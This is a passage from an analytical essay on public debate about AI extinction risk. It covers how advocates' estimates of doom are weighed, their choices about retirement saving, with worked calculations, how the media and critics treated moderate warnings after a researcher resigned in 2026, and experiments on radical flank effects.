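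His main reason is a selection effect. For many years a community of clever people has worked full-time on reasons to fear AI, and no community has put the same effort into reasons not to. A newcomer therefore finds many polished arguments for fearing AI and only a few hasty ones against. He compares this to reading Christian apologetics, where centuries of work by believers have produced arguments that ordinary readers will struggle to answer, whether or not God exists.

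A discount for this effect can be large without removing the risk. Suppose the arguments persuade someone that the chance of AI doom is 80 per cent, or odds of four to one. If she then decides that one-sided research has made the case look four times as strong as it is, her odds fall to one to one and her estimate to 50 per cent. The same discount would reduce an estimate of 10 per cent to a little under 3 per cent.

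Sempere is also suspicious of social pressure. He noticed that people tend to become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many safety researchers live, and took this as a sign that something other than argument was influencing them. He felt pressure in his own circle to treat Soares's objection to Carlsmith as settled, though he would rather have given both views some weight. He also distrusts long arguments built on loosely defined concepts, such as "general intelligence", because small errors in each can add up. Similarly, Katja Grace suspects that people treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited, for instance by assuming that AI systems under some pressure to pursue goals will pursue them without limit.

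His last reason was that AI had changed. People developed many of the classic fears before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, became the dominant approach, and he was unsure which still applied. He also thought AI might meet some agreed definition of AGI but be less transformative than people had expected.

A commenter who thinks the case for extreme risk is very strong disputed most of this. He argued that so many people have looked for arguments in both directions that they are unlikely to have all missed a decisive one. He added that social pressure outside the community pushes the other way and is stronger, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds ridiculous to most people. He also thought deep learning makes things worse, since developers understand and control the resulting systems less well. Another reader, whose estimate was about 5 per cent, said he had already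 allowed for Sempere's worries by discounting what the most alarmed experts told him. Someone else wondered whether people say 5 per cent when they only mean that they can't rule it out, and asked why so few say 0.1 per cent.

Sempere's doubts about how much AI would change have held up worst, because AI has since advanced far faster than most forecasters expected. The selection effect has probably weakened too, since Pinker, Barnett and others now argue seriously for the opposite case, and outsiders such as Gowers have started to examine the arguments themselves. But the people who give the highest estimates still mostly learned the subject from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

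## What do advocates' choices about savings, study and children show?

Fear of AI has led some people not to save for retirement, to leave university or to decide against having children. Critics have used these choices to portray worry about AI as fanaticism, but few cases are known, and the reasons people gave were often milder than those in the headlines.

### Who has changed their plans

The most famous case is Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an August 2025 article in The Atlantic, reported that Soares puts no money into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he told Wong. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he repeated this on a podcast in October 2026, saying he still had the account from his time at Google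 but had not contributed for ten years. He thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, but added, "I don't think it's inevitable."

Soares left Google in 2014, and Americans generally can't keep paying into a former employer's 401(k), so the detail about the account is less dramatic than it sounds. But he also said that he does not save for retirement.

Wong heard "a similar rationale" from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which suggests that Hendrycks doesn't save either. Several AI researchers and other technology workers told Rob Price of Business Insider that they had stopped saving for retirement and planned to spend what they had within a few years (interviews republished in Chinese in 不懂经, 2026, *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*). Daniel Kokotajlo said that he has less money every year.

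Price also interviewed a safety researcher, identified by the pseudonym Henry, who had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work and gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. Henry thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that within a few years AI would become powerful enough to threaten everyone. He was building a shelter against engineered germs from a pressurised tent and air filters, for under $10,000 including three years of food, which suggests he thought he had a good chance of surviving.

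At least three students have left university over AI, but only one is on record as fearing that she might die before graduating. Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023, told Forbes, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." Landymore repeated her account in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* for Futurism, a technology news site. The other two, described in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), left because AI was developing so quickly. All three went to work at the Center for AI Safety, so leaving was a way to work on the problem. Many students also drop out to join AI companies, and that is not usually seen as a sign of despair.

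There is less evidence about children, and most of it comes from comments on internet forums. In one LessWrong discussion, three people gave AI as a reason for not having children or for being less likely to. One did not want their children to die early. Another feared a future full of extreme suffering more than extinction. The third also mentioned a partner's age and said that adoption was still possible. A fourth person drew nearly the opposite conclusion and was thinking of having children without saving up first. Four commenters are too few to show how common these views are.

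### How the story changed in retelling

Hendrycks told The Atlantic that by the time he could draw on any retirement funds, he expected a world in which "everything is fully automated", and then added, "if we're around". Tangermann's Futurism article, *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, carried the label "AI Death Cult" and reported that Hendrycks was "also expecting humanity to no longer be around by his retirement". Another website made the same claim. Both had replaced Hendrycks's reason with Soares's. Given his high p(doom), Hendrycks may well believe this, but his words to The Atlantic left open whether humanity would still be around.

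Soares's remarks of October 2026 changed in a similar way when they were reported. The headline of *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026), also in Futurism, continued "Because He's So Sure We're All Going to Die", and the site's summary referred to the "certainty" of an AI apocalypse. Yet Wilkins quoted Soares as saying that it was not inevitable, and reported Soares's estimate as over 50 per cent. That could mean 95 per cent, but it could also mean 55, which is far from certainty.

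Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) presented as news a decision Soares had made a decade earlier, years before ChatGPT existed. Readers could easily have thought that the latest AI systems had frightened him into it. The earlier date is in some ways more awkward for him, because he has missed ten years in which share prices mostly rose.

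Blair's remark "I might not be alive" became a headline in which AGI "Will Kill Everyone Before She Can Graduate". She told Forbes that extinction follows in "a large majority of the scenarios", but she gave no date. Hooper, a blogger for The Times of Israel, called the student departures an "exodus". The Chinese version of Price's interviews has a title about people who no longer pay social insurance, but American employees can't simply stop paying it because contributions are compulsory.

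### What a risk of doom does to retirement savings

The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) discussed whether such a risk is a reason not to invest in a pension. At a moderate estimate, the risk hardly changes the calculation of whether to invest.

Suppose someone will retire in 30 years and thinks that, with probability p, their savings will be worthless by then. The expected value of the savings is multiplied by 1 − p. Spreading that loss evenly over the 30 years turns it into an extra yearly discount, r, which is easier to compare with interest rates and fees:

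1 − p = e^(−30r), so r = −ln(1 − p) / 30

A 10 per cent chance of doom over 30 years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.35 per cent a year (−ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105, divided by 30). Many people pay about the same percentage in annual investment fund fees.

| Chance that savings become worthless | Extra yearly discount | Expected value of $1,000 after 30 years at 4% above inflation | Share of income to save, if 15% would otherwise be right |
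|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $3,243 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.35% | $2,919 | 13.7% |
| 35% | 1.4% | $2,108 | 10.3% |
| 50% | 2.3% | $1,622 | 8.1% |
| 95% | 10% | $162 | 0.9% |

The last column comes from a simple model in which people live on their earnings now and their savings later, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice as much to spend. Real households have other pensions and worries, but the pattern should hold. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 per cent should save almost as much as anyone else, while someone at 95 per cent has little reason to save.

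A 50 per cent risk would not by itself justify saving nothing. But Soares's figure covers only the next ten years, and he said "more than 50%" in reply to a question that mentioned 50 per cent, so his estimate for 30 years may be much higher. He may also think his money does more good now.

The calculation exaggerates the case against saving in one respect, since people can spend their savings early. A participant in the forum discussion *Rational retirement plans* argued that investing for ten years is nearly the same as investing for 40, because the money is for "the foreseeable future". Americans who empty a retirement account early usually pay tax and a 10 per cent penalty, but a saver who saw disaster coming a year ahead could still spend most of the money.

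Automation could affect the value of saving more than the risk of doom does. Suppose the chance of doom is 10 per cent and, if humanity survives, there is an even chance that machines do all the work. If full automation makes everything so cheap that private savings are pointless, the expected value of savings falls to 45 per cent of normal (0.9 × 0.5). But if it triples the value of investments while wages disappear, the expected value of savings rises to 180 per cent (0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 3)), and people without savings could be in serious trouble.

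Elon Musk expects the first of these, and says saving for retirement "won't matter" because AI will create abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, Fortune). Schrager replied that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics, though she is optimistic enough about it to hold shares through an index fund (*Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, 2026). Musk and Soares give the same financial advice for opposite reasons, so a decision not to save is weak evidence of anyone's p(doom). Many people who hold neither view don't save either. Fortune (2026) cited a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 per cent of American adults had enough savings to cover three months of expenses.

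### Hypocrites if they save, fanatics if they don't

The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99 per cent chance of AI making humanity extinct in about ten years. Afterwards Bloom asked him whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the question, and Bloom guessed that the professor's views did not affect how he lived. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have similarly challenged people who predict doom.

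Advocates who save look like hypocrites, while those who don't, like Soares, attract stories about death cults. Different people make these complaints, and they don't strictly contradict each other, since saving might show insincerity and not saving might show poor judgement. But if a critic would believe the prediction less whether or not the advocate saved, the advocate's behaviour didn't change the critic's mind.

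Bloom's question was still fair to ask that professor. By the formula above, a 99 per cent risk is equivalent to a discount of about 15 per cent a year, and hardly anyone would save at that rate. If the professor was saving normally, he was probably less sure than he said, or had never applied his forecast to his own life. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent ought to be saving, so their saving would not cast doubt on their estimate.

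Not saving is better evidence of sincerity, because it will cost Soares a good deal if he is wrong. It counts against the suggestion that people like him exaggerate for attention or money. But it doesn't make the prediction more likely to be true, as plenty of sincere people have given up their possessions before a doomsday that never came.

Normal behaviour is weak evidence of disbelief too. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 53 per cent of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Most of them evidently still go to work. Some may not have meant their answer very seriously, but it is also hard to know what they should do instead.

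### Why worried people recommend ordinary plans

Several writers who take the danger seriously advise against dramatic choices. Mowshowitz (2023) gives the most detailed advice in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He thought AGI would very likely wipe out everything of value if people built it reasonably soon, though he was less sure of this than Yudkowsky. He still told readers to save for retirement, have children and avoid heavy debt other than a mortgage, on the principle that "Normal Life is Worth Living".

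His main reason is that nobody knows whether or when transformative AI will arrive. People who spend everything now gain less than they expect, because each extra luxury adds less than the one before, and they suffer badly if the world carries on. Savings would also be useful in many strange futures, including ones where money could help prevent a disaster. He doubts a life of pure fun would stay enjoyable for more than about a year. On children, he wrote that he would rather exist for a while than never exist.

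Mowshowitz also warned that people in a close circle can talk one another into drastic decisions. He gave the example of Cate Hall, who had publicly admitted to being badly wrong in this way, and said he had seen others do the same. He also wrote that nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, "famously" paid nothing into their pensions because they expected to die in a war, but a reader who looked for a source found none.

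Other worried people live much as he recommends. Kaufman, in *Personal AI Planning*, thinks AI could bring serious changes within two to five years, and he takes this into account in his work on detecting dangerous pathogens. Outside work, he still saves for retirement, books dance performances a year ahead and raises his children for roughly the world of the recent past. Wise (2024), in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, did not want to be "a crackpot" who wrongly expected a strange future and failed to prepare her children for a fairly normal one.

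Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave much the same answer when asked about having children. According to Digital Today, he said there was too much uncertainty and that people should "just do what you were going to do", but admitted this answer was unsatisfying.

This advice best suits people with long or uncertain timelines. If someone gives humanity a 95 per cent chance of ending within ten years, a pension is close to useless, and "save anyway" only makes sense as a hedge against that estimate being wrong. The forum post *How much money should we be saving for retirement* makes a more moderate proposal, to save a fixed fraction of the normal amount, which is close to the recommendation in the last column of the table.

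### The demand that believers bet on doom

Another common challenge is that people who expect doom should bet on it. Nobody can collect winnings after extinction, so the believer has to receive the money first. In a bet with Caplan, Yudkowsky received $100 at the start and must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if humanity is still here.

Caplan in effect lent Yudkowsky money for 13 years at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, and Yudkowsky need not repay it if the world ends. If a dollar in 2030 is worth the same to Yudkowsky as a dollar at the start, he expects to come out ahead if he thinks doom by 2030 is more likely than not. If he would rather have money sooner, a lower probability is enough. Taking the bet therefore shows that he was serious, but not that he was nearly certain.

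Ordinary loans work similarly. Someone who borrows for ten years at 5 per cent above inflation must repay $1.63 for every dollar. With a 10 per cent chance that the world ends first, the expected repayment is $1.47, still more than the dollar borrowed. With a 95 per cent chance, it is 8 cents. Even then, as Mowshowitz pointed out, borrowers who might have to repay need to keep money in reserve, and borrowing is worthwhile only if they have something very good to spend the money on.

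Cowen has suggested betting against the stock market, or buying investments that pay off when prices swing wildly. This could work if AI caused a slow disaster that investors noticed in time. It would fail if the disaster was sudden, and it could ruin someone who predicted the disaster correctly but got the date wrong. For example, an investor who bet on a crash in 2030 might go bankrupt during an AI boom, even if AI killed everyone in 2032.

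The challenge is strongest against people who say the world will almost certainly end very soon. Mowshowitz agrees that this is easy to say and that others should check whether such people act on their words. But he objects when sceptics notice that nobody will stake everything on doom and conclude that they can ignore the possibility. Homeowners who put the chance of a fire at 1 per cent buy insurance, even though they don't live as though the house will burn down.

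## Are people who give moderate estimates dismissed in the same way?

In September 2026, critics treated people who put the risk of extinction at little more than 10 per cent much as they had treated Yudkowsky in 2023. The critics called them a doomsday cult, crazy people or salesmen for the AI industry. Most of these attacks did not depend on anyone who thinks doom is nearly certain. But politicians and journalists also took the moderate warnings more seriously than they had taken Yudkowsky's essay.

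### The warnings and their numbers

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI that summer. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the most quoted post, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

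Coxon was reporting what other people believe and gave no probability, so somebody with a p(doom) of 5 per cent could have written the same sentence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, gave the number less than an hour and a half later. He replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger's period runs to 2036 and Coxon's only to about 2030, so he did not quite confirm Coxon's deadline.

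Others in the industry agreed with the general point. In replies collected by the news site Zeteo, Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but saw a number of ways for AI to go badly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to slow down without halting.

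In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September as he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, Paul Christiano (2026) put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. He stressed that these figures express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, presented the statement as backing for Coxon. But Christiano had not mentioned Coxon, and his estimate was for loss of control, after which he thought "most people could die".

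Later estimates were higher. In November, Constantin (2026) reported Christiano's figure in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That month, Wennerberg quoted the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who put the chance of a year in which misaligned AI makes normal life impossible at "maybe 20%".

| Who and when (2026) | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
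| Christiano, September | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |
| Shlegeris, November | Death, enslavement or collateral damage that ends normal life | 1 year | About 20% |

At a steady rate, Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, and Christiano's 15 per cent over three years is about 5 per cent a year. Both estimates are moderate, but Christiano put the near-term risk considerably higher than Hubinger's minimum.

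Two other figures from Christiano are easy to misquote. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised him as giving a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence *able* to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That forecast concerns what AI could do, and a capable system might not try. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That estimate is conditional on a course he was arguing against.

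### The doomsday cult charge

The bluntest use of the cult label was in Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial published three days after Coxon resigned. It opened with three quotations. The first, attributed to Coxon, was "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." It was followed by Greta Thunberg's 2018 warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years, and Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the next ten years.

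The sentence attributed to Coxon is not what he wrote. It has "can" where he wrote "could", and it leaves out the words showing that he was reporting other people's beliefs. The change of verb matters little by itself, since "can" is still weaker than "will", but the altered sentence appears next to two forecasts of disaster and reads like a third. He is quoted correctly further down. Thunberg's tweet was cut in a similar way, leaving out that she was passing on a news report of a climate scientist's warning.

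The editorial argued that there had been too many such predictions to worry about this one. It cited President Carter, who said in 1977 that the world "could use up all the proven reserves of oil" by the end of the next decade, and replied that proved reserves in the United States have since grown by 28 per cent. But Carter said "could", and the editorial left out his condition that oil consumption kept rising by 5 per cent a year.

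Failed warnings are weak evidence against an estimate of 10 per cent. The editorial mentions four earlier scares: fossil fuels, overpopulation, nuclear winter and the end of oil. If each had carried an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that none came true would still have been about 66 per cent (0.9⁴).

The editorial cites Ehrlich, Thunberg and Carter as precedents, a comparison that can be made without mentioning Yudkowsky. Issues & Insights published a second editorial on 15 September, which Beege Welborn reposted on the website Hot Air as *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (2026). It claimed that such a sudden panic "can't be organic". It gave two examples of earlier alarm, neither of which expressed near-certainty. Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that AI "could" end the human race, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in a 2023 statement for reducing "the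 risk of extinction".

Other conservative columnists also cited earlier predictions of disaster. Thomas (2026), in *Will AI cause Doomsday?*, compared the warnings to "Chicken Little" and "bogus predictions" about the climate, although he accurately reported that AI insiders were saying AI could "potentially" destroy humanity. Queen (2026), in *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All*, completed his headline with "Just Like Everything Else Was Supposed To".

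In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) attacked two moderate estimates of the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation, Hubinger's 10 per cent and Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent. He explained them by saying that "some people are just crazy", but he also argued that biological weapons that could kill billions are very hard to make, that several people have to approve a nuclear launch, and that banks keep backups that no network can reach. He recalled that in 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive, was too dangerous to release.

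The GPT-2 episode is a fair reason to discount Amodei's judgement somewhat. The practical obstacles are good arguments too, but to lower the estimate from 10 per cent to a level nobody needs to worry about, Sharp would have to show that these obstacles hold even against a system much more capable than the people who built it.

### Possibilities restated as predictions

Many people who wrote about Coxon made him sound surer than he was. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reprinted a reply to Coxon from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that he could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Coxon's conclusion about extinction was not definitive, and he had about three years' experience in the industry, mostly at OpenAI. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) paraphrased him as saying that humanity is "on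 a collision course with human extinction, and soon". It called the claim "absolutely preposterous", which is much easier to say of a collision course than of a one-in-ten risk.

Like the critics, TMZ exaggerated what Coxon said. It kept "could" in the headline of *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) but promised to tell readers "just how much time we have left", as though Coxon had set a date. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) objected to this kind of exaggeration. He noted that a date adds a further claim, because predicting dangerous AI by 2030 is different from predicting that it will also defeat every safeguard and kill everyone by then.

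Gary Marcus also restated the warning, and he relied on near-certain advocates more clearly than the others did. The title of Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, denies something that neither Coxon nor Hubinger had asserted. Marcus was otherwise fair to Coxon. He defended Coxon against people lying about his career and accepted that many staff at the AI companies sincerely hold these fears. But he noticed that Coxon had not set out an argument, presumed that Coxon's argument was "something similar" to the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and then criticised the book.

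Marcus's main objection to the book is that it gives a weak account of how AI would kill everyone. A superintelligence with a motive to take over would still have to annihilate a whole species, and he has never seen anyone in that camp explain convincingly how it would do so. The objection is reasonable and may also apply to Coxon, but it does not show that the chance of AI killing everyone is below 10 per cent. A reader could easily conclude that Coxon shares the book's confidence as well as its argument.

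Pinker did something similar in November, when he opened his essay against Scott Alexander with the extinction scene from *AI 2027*. Alexander helped write that scenario, so quoting it was fair, but he thinks extinction probably won't happen and puts the chance at one in three at most.

### Marketing and distraction

Critics who distrust the companies made a different complaint. Fortune (2026) reported that they saw talk of extinction as part of a push to make AI products seem all-powerful, and that Coxon denied such talk was a "marketing stunt".

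In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it, so he does not think the denial settles the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a warning that a technology could end civilisation implies that it is also capable of routine work such as answering customers' emails. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real. He discusses as a precedent the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, which was moderate compared with Yudkowsky's position.

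The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else by cultivating a myth of men so clever that only they understand what they are making. He suspects they now believe it themselves. He mentions Yudkowsky and Soares only alongside Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to show that Coxon's claims were not new. Ball thinks the best reply concerns "the framing", not "the numbers or probabilities", so his argument applies equally to a p(doom) of 10 per cent and one of 99 per cent. He is right that building AI does not make someone an authority on extinction, but that is a reason to examine their arguments, and it does not settle how large the risk is.

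Two journalists added that fear of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is doing now. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, listed pollution, fake nude images and disinformation, and described apocalyptic claims as a "tried-and-true way to build market hype". She reported that Coxon feared technology with "a good chance" of killing everyone in the next few years, a stronger claim than he made. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, kept the word "could" and warned that people who blindly believe such advocates will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval. Neither complaint depends on anyone being nearly certain. If talk of extinction does use up the public's attention, a 10 per cent warning that millions see will use up more than a 99 per cent warning that hardly anyone reads.

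Alexander calls the marketing theories "clearly false". He points out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried as those with one, and that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger with Yudkowsky and others in a 62-page debate in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. Alexander also argues that such a marketing plot would be very stupid.

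His evidence of sincerity is good, because somebody who held a belief in 2013 did not invent it to raise a share price in 2026. Coxon's own conduct also fits badly with the marketing theory. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, but this is weaker evidence because he hasn't had to do it.

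Some of Alexander's evidence is weaker. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years and left in 2023 partly so that he could speak freely. A list of famous people who worry about AI also can't show that company staff are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm. Like the critics, Alexander mixes very different estimates, from Hinton's 10–50 per cent to about 80 per cent for Daniel Kokotajlo.

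None of this answers Serazio, who never said that the warnings were insincere. Executives can believe something for years and still repeat it more often when it helps them. Marcus makes the related claim that investors "toss in billions more" whenever doomers say AI will kill everyone. Investment has grown during years of such warnings, but AI also became far more capable in those years, which would attract investors anyway. The warnings of September 2026 also worked against the companies' interests, because Senator Bernie Sanders used them to argue for a pause in AI development. Alexander is right that marketing does not explain why people hold these beliefs, though it may explain some of the publicity the beliefs get.

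### Who promoted the backlash

Some of the hostility came from people with a stake in keeping AI unregulated. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 X posts from dozens of accounts. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety with the "woke left". All nine predated Coxon's resignation and suddenly became more common after it.

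Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for that industry. They included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two advocacy groups linked to the industry, and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, which funds some of that advocacy. The White House retweeted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and at around the same time President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

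Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, and his article in the newsletter Model Republic sympathises with the people under attack. He acknowledges that well-funded groups promote the warnings too, and that several prolific critics have no known ties to the industry. His method is a bigger problem than his sympathies. He looked for accounts that were spreading the backlash and then measured how much they spread it, so he can't tell what share of all the criticism came from them. We would also expect a sharp rise in criticism after a post with over 160 million views if thousands of people were annoyed independently.

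The evidence shows that people linked to the industry pushed the criticism hard, but not that they started it or that most critics followed their lead. Coxon's side was also organised. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo sensibly treats this as an ordinary press embargo.

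People campaigning against regulation have little reason to care whether an opponent puts the risk at 10 or 99 per cent. Hubinger is arguably the more dangerous opponent, because a senior employee with a modest estimate is harder to portray as a crank.

### Extremity or an old stereotype?

The treatment differed somewhat. Wennerberg contrasts Hubinger and Shlegeris with Stop AI, a protest group whose posters say AI will kill everyone and whose members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates. People might call the protesters mad, he writes, but nobody would doubt that they mean it. Hubinger mentioned human extinction in the tone of "a fun little factoid" and kept working at Anthropic, which makes ordinary people wonder whether he believes it. Moderates may therefore face more suspicion of insincerity, as advocates who keep saving for retirement do. But Hubinger's employer probably matters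 more than his estimate, since he would have looked even stranger if he had said 90 per cent and stayed at Anthropic.

Moderates were also taken more seriously. In 2023 a White House briefing room laughed at the reporter's deadpan question about Yudkowsky's prediction. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence.

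Lichtenberg gives a reason to doubt that a lower estimate earns more respect. Jan Leike gave a similar and equally moderate warning when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and about 6 million people viewed it. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached roughly 1 million. If moderation explained Coxon's success, those two should have done better. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped Coxon, because Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. He adds that an idea can spread simply because people keep encountering it, whether it is true or false.

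If critics use the same labels for people who put the chance of doom at 10 per cent as for people who put it at 99 per cent, they are not reacting to how extreme the estimate is. They may object to the idea that AI could kill everyone, or to the regulation that might follow from it. In that case, Yudkowsky would have met much the same ridicule if he had said 15 per cent in 2023, and advocates today would gain little by lowering their estimates or softening their language.

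Critics in 2026 had already spent three years hearing about Yudkowsky, so a possible rival explanation for the same facts is that they had a fixed picture of a doomer and applied it to anyone who mentioned extinction. Marcus's article fits this well, because he filled in Coxon's missing argument with Yudkowsky and Soares's. So does an early example from Techdirt, where Nirit Weiss-Blatt described the 2023 request for a six-month pause and Yudkowsky's essay as two steps in one escalating panic. On this view, the moderates were dismissed because of what others had said, even when nobody named Yudkowsky.

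The stereotype is older than his famous statements. In January 2016, six years before "Death with Dignity", the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI, after warnings from Hawking and Elon Musk. Later critics often took their image of the doomsayer from debates on other subjects. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) called AI the favourite new topic of "secular doomsday preachers" who had previously worried about smartphones. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* said the "new Jeremiahs" of AI had taken over from climate campaigners.

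Advocates who are nearly certain of doom probably made this stereotype more vivid and supplied some memorable quotations. But when Issues & Insights alleged a doomsday cult in September 2026, it cited only Ehrlich, Thunberg and Carter as precedents, and it could have published nearly the same editorial if Yudkowsky had never written anything.

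## Do experiments show that extreme statements discredit moderate ones?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether hearing a near-certain prediction of doom makes people trust a more moderate expert less. The closest experiments are about protest movements, where one group's extreme tactics made a moderate group slightly more popular and its extreme aims had almost no effect. Experiments with dire messages about climate change and AI have mostly found small effects, and the best-known evidence that such messages backfire comes from fewer than 150 people. None of these studies included the public ridicule that Yudkowsky and others have received, which could do more damage than their statements.

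### Contrast and assimilation

An extreme speaker could change how an audience sees a moderate one in two opposite ways. The audience may find the moderate speaker more reasonable by comparison, which psychologists call contrast. Somebody who has just heard Yudkowsky say that everyone will die may think Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent sounds sober. Or the audience may judge both speakers by the extreme one, which is called assimilation, or guilt by association. The same listener might decide that Yudkowsky and Hinton are both doomers and ignore them.

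Sociologists call this influence within a movement the radical flank effect. It is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose. According to Haines's *Radical Flank Effects*, how radical a group is depends on how legitimate outside audiences find its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. A near-certain estimate of doom is hard to classify this way because it is a belief about what will happen, not an objective or a tactic, though the way people express it is rhetoric.

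Contrast and assimilation can affect the same listener at once, so an experiment usually measures only which is stronger. Historical cases are even harder to interpret. If moderates do well while radicals are active, the radicals may have helped them, but the radicals may also have turned to extreme methods because the moderates were getting all the attention.

### Radical groups and their moderate allies

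The best evidence for contrast comes from two online experiments in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). In one, 1,116 people read about two animal-rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. It wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals, and its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw animal blood over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everybody then read the same description of a moderate group that held peaceful demonstrations.

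The other experiment, with 1,656 people, did the same for the climate movement. In the radical version, activists damaged the property of fossil-fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

| Attitude to the moderate group | Other group used radical tactics | Other group used moderate tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.25 | 5.01 | 0.14 |
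| Animal rights: identification (7-point scale) | 4.44 | 4.09 | 0.19 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 73.2 | 69.3 | 0.14 |
| Climate: identification (100-point scale) | 59.0 | 53.8 | 0.17 |
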